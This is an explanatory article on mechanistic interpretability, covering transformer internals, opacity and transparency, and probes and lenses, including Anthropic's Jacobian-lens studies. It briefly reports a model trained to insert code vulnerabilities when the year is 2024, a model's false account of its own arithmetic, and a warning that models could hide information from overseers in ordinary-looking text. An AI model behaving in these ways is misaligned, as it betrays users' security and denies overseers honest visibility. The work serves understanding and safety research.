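# How far neural networks can be understood from the inside, and forecasts of interpretability progress

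## What is inside a neural network, and what it would mean to understand it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or a text in numerical form, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and outputs numbers. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of parameters. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this field concerned with finding the internal computations that cause a behaviour.

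A network's developers can inspect every parameter and record every intermediate number while the network runs, but they generally cannot explain how those numbers lead to a right or wrong answer. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the series in which Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes its interpretability research, introduces large language models with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The reason is the way such networks are created.

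### How training sets the parameters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training starts with random parameters and a huge body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that follows and computes the loss, a measure of prediction error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the token a probability of 50%, about 4.6 if it gave 1%, and zero if it gave 100%. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the average loss, shifts all the parameters a little in the better direction, and moves on to the next batch of text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner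 Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the aim as maximising the likelihood of the training text, which is equivalent to minimising the average loss.

People choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but not the algorithm that the finished parameters carry out. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the resulting capabilities "are not designed by humans". In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, he explains, but no line of code explains why a language model picks one word over another in a summary. He compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but doesn't plan the exact shape.

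Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers to compare a neural network with compiled software. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens the parameters to a program's binary, the long string of machine instructions that a computer executes, and the interpretability researcher to an engineer trying to work out what the binary does. The comparison fails in one important respect, because an ordinary binary comes from source code that somebody wrote, so the engineer knows that a readable version exists. The speaker in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that with a network "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Researchers therefore have to find out whether a trained network has a readable description at all.

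### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture, which dates from 2017. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model correctly continued with "Austin". A transformer computes that prediction at the last position in the prompt, which holds the word "is".

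The first step is a table lookup. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row of numbers, its embedding, and the row for "is" becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who set out this way of viewing the architecture, give its width as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its result to the vector $h$ that it finds:

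$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

At the start, the vector at "is" holds no information about Dallas. Attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer, bring it there. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position $i$ by one matrix to get a "query" $q_i$, and the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by two others to get a "key" $k_j$ and a "value" $v_j$. It scores each position by how well key and query match, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

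$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, often 64 or 128, and the softmax converts any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The head then averages the values, using these numbers as weights, multiplies the result by a final matrix and adds it to the stream at position $i$. A head that puts most of its weight on "Dallas" would therefore copy information about the city to the position of "is". Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

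The MLP works on each position separately, and it is where the neurons are. In a language model, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. With $x$ for the residual stream vector that the layer reads, and leaving out constant offsets, Ferrando and colleagues write the whole layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g\!\left(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u\right)$$

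Neuron $u$ has two vectors, both fixed after training. The first, $w^{\text{in}}_u$, detects a pattern. Its dot product with $x$ is large when the stream contains that pattern. A simple nonlinear function $g$ turns the dot product into the neuron's activation $n_u$. The layer then multiplies the second vector, $w^{\text{out}}_u$, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The neuron can therefore change the stream only along one fixed line, by an amount that depends on the input.

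For example, suppose the stream is two numbers wide, the neuron's input vector is (1, 1), its output vector is (0, 0.5), and $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the stream holds (1, 2), the dot product is 3, so the activation is 3 and the neuron adds (0, 1.5) to the stream. If the stream holds (−2, 1), the dot product is −1, so the activation is 0 and the neuron adds nothing.

Terms vary from paper to paper. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) calls $w^{\text{out}}_u$ the "output vector", while *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes it as a column of the layer's "down-projection" matrix. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use gated MLPs, which compute the activation from two input vectors instead of one, but the writing step is the same.

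After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at "is" by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and "Austin" gets the highest probability.

Because every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP neurons. An analyst can therefore calculate how much any single neuron contributed directly to the score for "Austin". This calculation explains only a limited amount, mainly because a neuron in an early layer also changes what all the later layers read, and their nonlinear functions can turn that change into almost anything. A normalisation step also rescales the stream before each layer reads it, though this is a minor complication for a given input. The number of neurons is a further difficulty. Elhage and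 colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a model with 50 layers and a 10,000-dimensional stream would have two million neurons.

### Parameters, activations, neurons and features

After training, a network's parameters are the same for every input, while its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, differ from one input to the next. Olah compares the parameters to a program and the activations to the state of the program's memory while it runs. Most techniques for looking inside a model start from activations because researchers can match them with the text that produced them.

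Neurons are parts of the architecture, so anyone with access to the model can list them all. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. Any claim that a network has a particular feature is a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature represents a concept only if its activation predicts when the concept is present and it causally affects behaviour that involves the concept. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, concede that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

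The simplest possibility would be one neuron per feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates strongly whenever the word is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, and that moves the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher turns it up or down. A single neuron is more likely to mean something by itself than a single coordinate of the residual stream, but it may not. Rotating the stream, and adjusting all the matrices that touch it to match, would not change the model's outputs, so its individual coordinates have no special role. Rotating the neurons would change the outputs, because the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately. Researchers have found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions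 by letting the features overlap. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found single neurons quite usable for tracing what causes an output.

### Correlation and intervention

Suppose some of a model's activations are high whenever a text is about Texas. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations, could then identify such texts with high accuracy. This would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since the activations might be a by-product that does not affect its answer.

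Researchers test what a component does by intervening on it. In an ablation, they switch the component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they record the component's activation on one input and insert it while the model processes a second input. If the output changes to fit the first input, the component carries information that the answer depends on.

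Lindsey and colleagues did both kinds of experiment on the Dallas prompt. They had found groups of features that seemed to represent Dallas, Texas and the idea of a capital. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" group, the Texas features changed little and the model gave completions that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features in the original run with California features, taken from a run of the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

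This is good evidence that the model passes through an intermediate "Texas" step and does not only recall a memorised sentence. The same study also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside this step, so the step does not fully explain the answer. The interventions were also forceful, since the researchers suppressed a group by pushing its features to a negative multiple of their normal value, a state the model might never reach by itself. Failed interventions are ambiguous too, because other components sometimes compensate for a disabled one. Barez and colleagues therefore treat changing a behaviour by intervening as a much weaker result than precisely identifying its mechanism.

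### Why good behaviour does not reveal the mechanism

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear reason to study the inside of a model as well as test what it does. It uses networks so small that a test can cover every input. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a picture that shows everything the network does.

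One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network with the same layout random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

The networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's intermediate images are a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the output layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, one weight opened or closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. The same kind of change in the trained network only smeared and distorted the picture. The researchers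 also viewed the trained network along directions other than its individual neurons and still found disorder, which suggests that it isn't just as orderly as the bred network when viewed another way.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models suffer from the same disorder, but toy images are too little evidence for such a broad claim. The skulls do show that even a perfect score on every possible input doesn't establish which mechanism a network uses. That mechanism determines what happens when someone modifies the network, as developers do whenever they train a model further.

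The problem is worse for language models, because no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that only used 2023 would find nothing wrong. Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable alternative. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and when Lindsey and colleagues asked how, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But when they examined its features, they found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while a second worked out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combined to give 95. Models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations in their training text, which need not match the method they learned for doing it.

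Behavioural tests remain quick and inexpensive to run, and they cover far more of a model's behaviour than any internal analysis currently can. They can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, we understand a network's decisions if we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better. Understanding comes in degrees, and systems range from opaque, meaning nobody can explain how they work, through translucent to transparent. How far researchers can get with today's networks depends on which internal states and mechanisms they can read reliably, how much of the network's computation those readings account for, and how soon the readings could account for enough of it to predict what a model will do in an untested situation.

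## Opaque, translucent and transparent systems

A system is opaque if people can observe its inputs and outputs but nobody can explain its internal workings. It is translucent if they can reliably read some of its internal states or mechanisms but not others, and transparent if they know its mechanism well enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs. This working scale is not an established standard. It draws on distinctions that philosophers and computer scientists have made for various purposes, often without agreeing on terms.

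### Three tests

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, describe a system as opaque to people who have limited access to the elements that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling its behaviour. They take access to an element to mean knowing where it is and what role it plays, so a list of a network's parameters doesn't count. Explanation, prediction and control can each serve as a test of how opaque a system is.

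| Degree | What observers can predict | What they can explain | What they can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque | Only what past outputs suggest | No internal steps | Behaviour, by trial and error |
| Translucent | Outcomes that depend on the parts they can read | Some steps, with gaps between them | Some behaviours, with side effects they must test for |
| Transparent | Behaviour on new kinds of input, within a stated range and error | Every step that matters | Behaviour, with side effects they can work out beforehand |

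A small decision tree passes all three tests. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) uses one that checks an object's colour and then its shape. The tree outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. Anyone who reads the tree can predict and explain its output for a blue box, and can tell that relabelling the red-box branch would change the output only for red boxes.

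Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt is translucent because researchers could read and change the intermediate "Texas" step, but that step does not fully explain the answer.

A system can do well on one test and badly on another. Suppose a chess program searches every continuation four half-moves deep and picks the move with the best worst case. Its rule fits on a page, but even its programmer usually has to run it to find out what it will play. The rule still lets people make predictions about games nobody has played, for example that the program will never miss a forced mate in two. General predictions like this matter more for untested situations than predicting each exact output.

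It is also possible to predict an outcome without explaining it. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* cites Ray Fair's 1978 model of elections, in which a strong economy keeps the governing party in power. The correlation is fairly robust, but critics did not accept it as a satisfying theory because it left out how the economy affects the vote.

Other authors grade transparency differently. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) has a level at which users can form faithful but approximate mental models of a system, followed by one at which those mental models are accurate, which is close to the step from translucent to transparent. *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) has eight levels, based on features of a system's design such as simplicity and randomness. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) also has eight, but they rank what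 tools for inspecting models can do, up to exposing deceptive models in the worst case.

Systems between opaque and transparent have several names. *Bypass Observation* (2026), a design for reading a language model's layers while it runs, calls the result "semi-transparent" or "gray-box". In research on extracting rules from neural networks, "translucency" described the extraction method, not the network. *Understanding the data*, an overview of that research, uses the term for whether a method analyses individual nodes.

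### What people fail to understand about a network

Creel distinguishes three things a person may know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm it carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. A person can have any one of these without the others. For instance, when a cosmic ray flips a bit in a balloon-borne telescope, studying the algorithm and the code won't reveal the fault.

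A researcher with a neural network's weights and an input image can calculate every neuron's response, layer by layer, through to the classification. Creel argues that in all but the smallest networks, the researcher would still not know why the network got the image right or how much each neuron contributed, so the network would remain functionally opaque. Human-written programs can be functionally opaque too. Climate models accumulate "kludges", unprincipled local fixes that make the program work, and these can obscure what algorithm the whole model follows.

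Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of functional opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot explain on inspection why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot explain how its training data led to its parameters. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on a scan or by noting that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

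To find the causes of opacity, Søgaard takes a simple, transparent model and adds one property at a time. Size alone can make a model inference-opaque, because nobody can follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions, but it does not make a model training-opaque. In a naive Bayes classifier, which combines probabilities estimated separately for each input property, every parameter is easy to calculate from the training data, however many there are. Nonlinearity, which people often blame for the opacity of neural networks, is not enough to cause either kind of opacity, since the small tree for coloured shapes is nonlinear and still transparent.

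Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which gives information about an output after the model has produced it and may not reveal how it did so. Claude's claim that it had carried the one is a false post hoc explanation. Other post hoc explanations can be useful, such as when a diagnostic system points to similar past cases.

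In the strictest sense that Lipton considers, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Language models are far from meeting this standard. A model with a billion parameters needs roughly a billion multiplications to process one token, which would take a person about 32 years at one per second without a break. Simple types of model can also fail to meet it, and Lipton notes that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

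A weaker requirement is that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, but those meanings can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) and Lipton mean different things by transparency when they discuss training. The paper says that the training procedure is transparent and only the trained model is opaque, because people know every step of the procedure, and students in a first machine learning course often write it themselves. Lipton says that deep learning lacks transparency even at the level of the training procedure, because people can't prove in advance that it will succeed on a new problem.

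Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, set a demanding goal, mechanistic transparency, in the June 2018 blog post *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. It roughly means having tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal but readable version of a program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a similar aim of completely specifying a network's computation. A standard sorting algorithm is transparent in this sense, but a student's working in an exam is not, because it explains one answer and not how the student would tackle every other question. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan wants developers to establish whether a system will behave badly before they deploy it, which requires knowing how it would behave on inputs they haven't tried.

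### Transparent to whom, and for what

The same decision tree can be transparent to one person and opaque to another. If a company keeps the tree secret, customers can only study its inputs and outputs, a point that *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes about proprietary systems generally. Transparency also depends on a person's purpose. Facchini and Termine describe a molecular biologist who wants to know how genetic mutations cause a disease. For this purpose, a tree that predicts the disease from the mutations may be as opaque as a deep network, since neither shows what happens in the body.

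A laptop shows why the level of description matters. Probably nobody could explain how a laptop loads a web page down to the individual logic gates, but its makers understand it well enough to build it and find its faults. Different specialists know the processor, the memory and the operating system, and how these parts work together. A nineteenth-century physicist given the same laptop would find it opaque.

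Any claim of transparency should therefore state its limits. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (2024) calls a model transparent if it covers all relevant aspects of a system, within preset boundaries and permissible error, and an observer with enough knowledge can follow its inner workings.

How well researchers understand a language model depends heavily on the level at which they describe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that researchers know essentially everything about how a network runs as matrix multiplications, but lack a comparable account of the algorithm that those multiplications carry out. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while guaranteeing that a critical system is safe may require a very precise one. They quote a maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network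 at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision.

### The dispute over the term "black box"

Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. Some researchers reject the term because developers can read every number in a network, repeat any computation exactly and alter whatever they like. Training constantly uses this access. Nobody can do the same with a human brain, and Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose relied on this contrast when they called AI systems "white boxes" in their essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023) objected to the term "white boxes" in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, but called this part of the reply "more nitpicky" than the main objections.

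The usual answer is that someone can have full access to a network without understanding it. One could write any output of a network as a single arithmetic expression with billions of terms. The expression would be complete and correct, but no reader would learn from it why the model produced one word rather than another. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* grants that a trained network is transparent in a "numerically trivial sense", because people can inspect the weights, but denies that people can survey the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will, but would still have to work out how the weather behaves.

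Both sides are partly right. Access lets developers change a network extensively, even if they don't understand it, and experiments such as activation patching require it. Søgaard, too, says that deep networks are in a sense "not opaque at all". But training acts on the outputs that developers measure, and these do not determine a network's internal organisation, as the two skull networks show. A network can therefore be fully open to inspection and still fail the tests of prediction and explanation. "Black box" is accurate for a customer who sees only a model's answers, but it wrongly suggests that researchers who have the weights can't look inside.

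### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself rather than the larger product, which includes search tools, prompts and a method of choosing words. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network rather than to convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every step from cause to effect. It does more than report a correlation, such as the one between temperature and ice cream sales, or name a purpose, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood. A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong.

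The definition goes with a strict notion of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires its intermediate steps to match. If $s_i$ is the intermediate result that the explanation gives for layer $i$, and $x_i$ is the model's actual activation there, then

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

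for inputs from the range of data that the explanation covers.

Suppose a network computes $x^2-1$. It might square the input and subtract 1, or it might multiply $x-1$ by $x+1$. Both methods give the same output for every input, so testing outputs cannot distinguish them. But for an input of 3, the first method produces 9 as an intermediate result, while the second produces 2 and 4. A researcher who finds a 9 in the activations, and shows that changing it changes the output accordingly, has good evidence for the first method.

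The demand for an unbroken chain, if taken literally, would exclude much useful work, including the incomplete account of the Dallas prompt. The definition is more useful as a description of what researchers are aiming for. It also depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. If that is false for some networks, a faithful explanation of them could still be useless to people.

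### Readable parts of an opaque network

One network can be transparent in one part and opaque in another because networks learn many computations, some much simpler than others. Researchers have fully explained a small network that does modular addition. They might understand how a large model adds two numbers but know almost nothing about how it assesses a legal argument. They may also be able to read a state, for instance with a probe, without knowing how the network produces or uses it.

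Creel warns against calling a whole program transparent because someone can follow its simplest case, such as one in which it immediately returns an error message. The same applies to the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. An analyst could correctly explain how it handled a particular 2023 prompt without learning that its code would become vulnerable when the year changed. Understanding the model would mean knowing which conditions switch it from one computation to another.

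The boundary can also lie between a network and the text it writes. Roger, in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, considers AI systems that do their complex reasoning in English, which people can at least partly read, even though the computation behind each token remains hidden. A transformer can perform only about as many sequential steps per token as it has layers. If it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, that limit is multiplied by the number of tokens, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens could take up to 100,000 steps. A model might therefore have to work out difficult plans in the text. Roger gave the hypotheses only about a 20% chance of being true, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives before 2030, and warned that training could lead models to hide information in text that looks ordinary.

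Developers could also create such a boundary on purpose. *Giving AIs safe motivations* discusses "open agency", which roughly means building more transparent agents from components that are still black boxes. People could then check the messages between the components without understanding each component. The whole system might still do something that people can't detect from any single message. The same difficulty exists inside a network. Each parameter is one number with a simple local effect, but the behaviour that is hard to explain comes from billions of parameters acting together.

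## Reading what a network represents: probes, lenses and verbal readouts

Researchers can sometimes tell that a model has identified Texas without knowing how it computed this from the word "Dallas". A probe tests an activation for one property the researcher has chosen. A lens lists the words the activation makes the model more likely to output, and a verbal readout describes the activation in sentences.

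Input attribution, an older family of methods, scores each part of the input by how much it affected the output. For an image classifier, a saliency map highlights the pixels where a slight increase in brightness would most change the score for a label such as "dog". On the Dallas prompt, input attribution would probably highlight "Dallas" and "capital", but it could not reveal the "Texas" step, because Texas does not appear in the prompt. Saliency maps can also look convincing even when they depend little on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised many of a network's trained parameters and found that some methods still produced much the same map.

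### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish texts about Texas from other texts. The researcher collects a few thousand texts and labels each one 1 if it is about Texas and 0 if it is not. The next step is to run the model on all of them and record the residual stream vector $h$ at one layer, at the last token of each text. A linear probe turns this vector into a probability:

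$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ to make $p$ high for texts labelled 1 and low for the others, while the model's parameters stay fixed. If $h$ had only two entries and training gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, a text with $h = (2, 1)$ would score 2, making $p$ about 0.88, and a text with $h = (0, 1)$ would score −2, making $p$ about 0.12. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts not used to train it.

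Even with high accuracy, the probe might be detecting cattle ranching rather than Texas, if ranching came up more often in the texts labelled 1. Testing it on texts about ranches in Wyoming and opera in Houston would help show which one it detects.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Suppose a probe labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned labels made up afterwards, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a linear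 probe scores 97% on the real task and 70% on the control task, its selectivity is 27 points. If a larger, nonlinear probe scores 97% and 93%, its selectivity is only 4 points, and its 97% is much weaker evidence about the network.

Even a selective probe may detect a by-product that the model never uses. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers using probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Only interventions can show which of this information a model uses.

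### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Probes answer only the questions that researchers think to ask, and each question needs labelled examples. A lens needs no labels, because it borrows the model's own vocabulary. The simplest one, the logit lens, takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix $W_U$ straight away, as if no layers remained:

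$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The method works reasonably well in late layers, because each layer only adds to the stream and few additions remain. But it assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer, and in early layers it mostly produces nonsense.

The tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final output. But when the model has to work out an unstated intermediate step, the lens tends to show the final answer instead. On the Dallas prompt, it would tend to show "Austin" where a researcher hoped to find "Texas".

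In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and calculate how a tiny change in it would change the final layer's stream at the same position and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, with one number for each pair of entries in the two vectors. Writing $L$ for the final layer, the researchers average it over source positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts:

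$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ over all prompts and all pairs with } t' \ge t$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which then stands in for all the layers that follow:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the vector unchanged.

The averaging separates what an activation tends to make the model output from its effect in one prompt. For example, nudging the stream along a "spider" direction in three contexts might raise the score for "spider" by 1, 2 and 3. The score for "eight" might change by 3, 0 and −3, because only the first context asks about legs. From the first context alone, the direction would seem to mean "eight", but across all three, the score for "spider" rises by 2 on average and the average change for "eight" is zero.

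*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, suggests why rates of change work better than a map fitted to data. A fitted map picks up whatever tends to follow from a concept by the final layer, including conclusions that later layers draw from it. The Jacobian measures the effect of a nudge too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the stream contains now. The review attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the J-lens's use of later positions. For instance, "basketball" is an unlikely next token after "Michael Jordan" but may well come up soon.

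If activations followed a normal distribution, a function's average rate of change would equal the slope of its best-fitting linear map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses such a result to connect the J-lens to the best possible linear readout, and shows how real activations and nonlinear layers make the two differ.

*MicroLens* (2026) found that the J-lens showed answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. When prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the correct answer was often the top word in the residual stream before the model had written any reasoning. This happened for 89–92% of questions that required a lookup and 39–63% of those that required several steps, but not for ordering puzzles.

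*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite result on a much older and smaller model. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers compared, and fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly helped. Too little data is probably not the reason. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, averaging over ten prompts worked almost as well as averaging over 1,000. Model size may matter more. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large commercial models and do not know whether smaller ones have an equally rich set of readable concepts.

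### What the J++ lens corrects

The J-lens gives every source position equal weight, although the rates of change at some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens.

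The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and includes an earlier improvement, the R-lens, which calculates the rates of change differently. The version in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, treats some quantities as fixed during this calculation, such as the factor by which a normalisation step rescales the stream, without changing the model's outputs. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that the change brought no benefit in the smallest models tested, but that the benefit grew with model size and was largest in a model with 284 billion parameters.

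In their tests, Ayonrinde and Lindsey found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably with the J++ lens than with either of its predecessors. Their post is a short update, and Anthropic's team asks readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

### The search for a global workspace

Global workspace theory is a proposal in neuroscience about why people can report and reason with only a small part of what their brains process. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to look for something with a similar function in language models. They took no position on whether models have subjective experience.

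At each layer, the J-lens supplies one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The "J-space" consists of all the vectors that one can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. To test whether the model uses a concept in this space, the researchers exchange it for another. They put the directions for the two tokens side by side in a matrix $V$, measure how much of each the activation $h$ contains, and swap the two amounts:

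$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\,(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts even when the directions overlap. The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions does not change.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

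Swapping the "spider" direction took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model represents the animal before it has computed the number of legs. If the "spider" direction already contained a trace of "8" and the swap were simply inserting a new answer, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Another experiment tested whether a model uses what a probe detects. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers found a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations on prompts that implied China and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split each direction into the part inside the J-space, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space produced the intended answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder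 did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values. Most of what this simple probe detected was therefore associated with the concept but had little effect on the answer.

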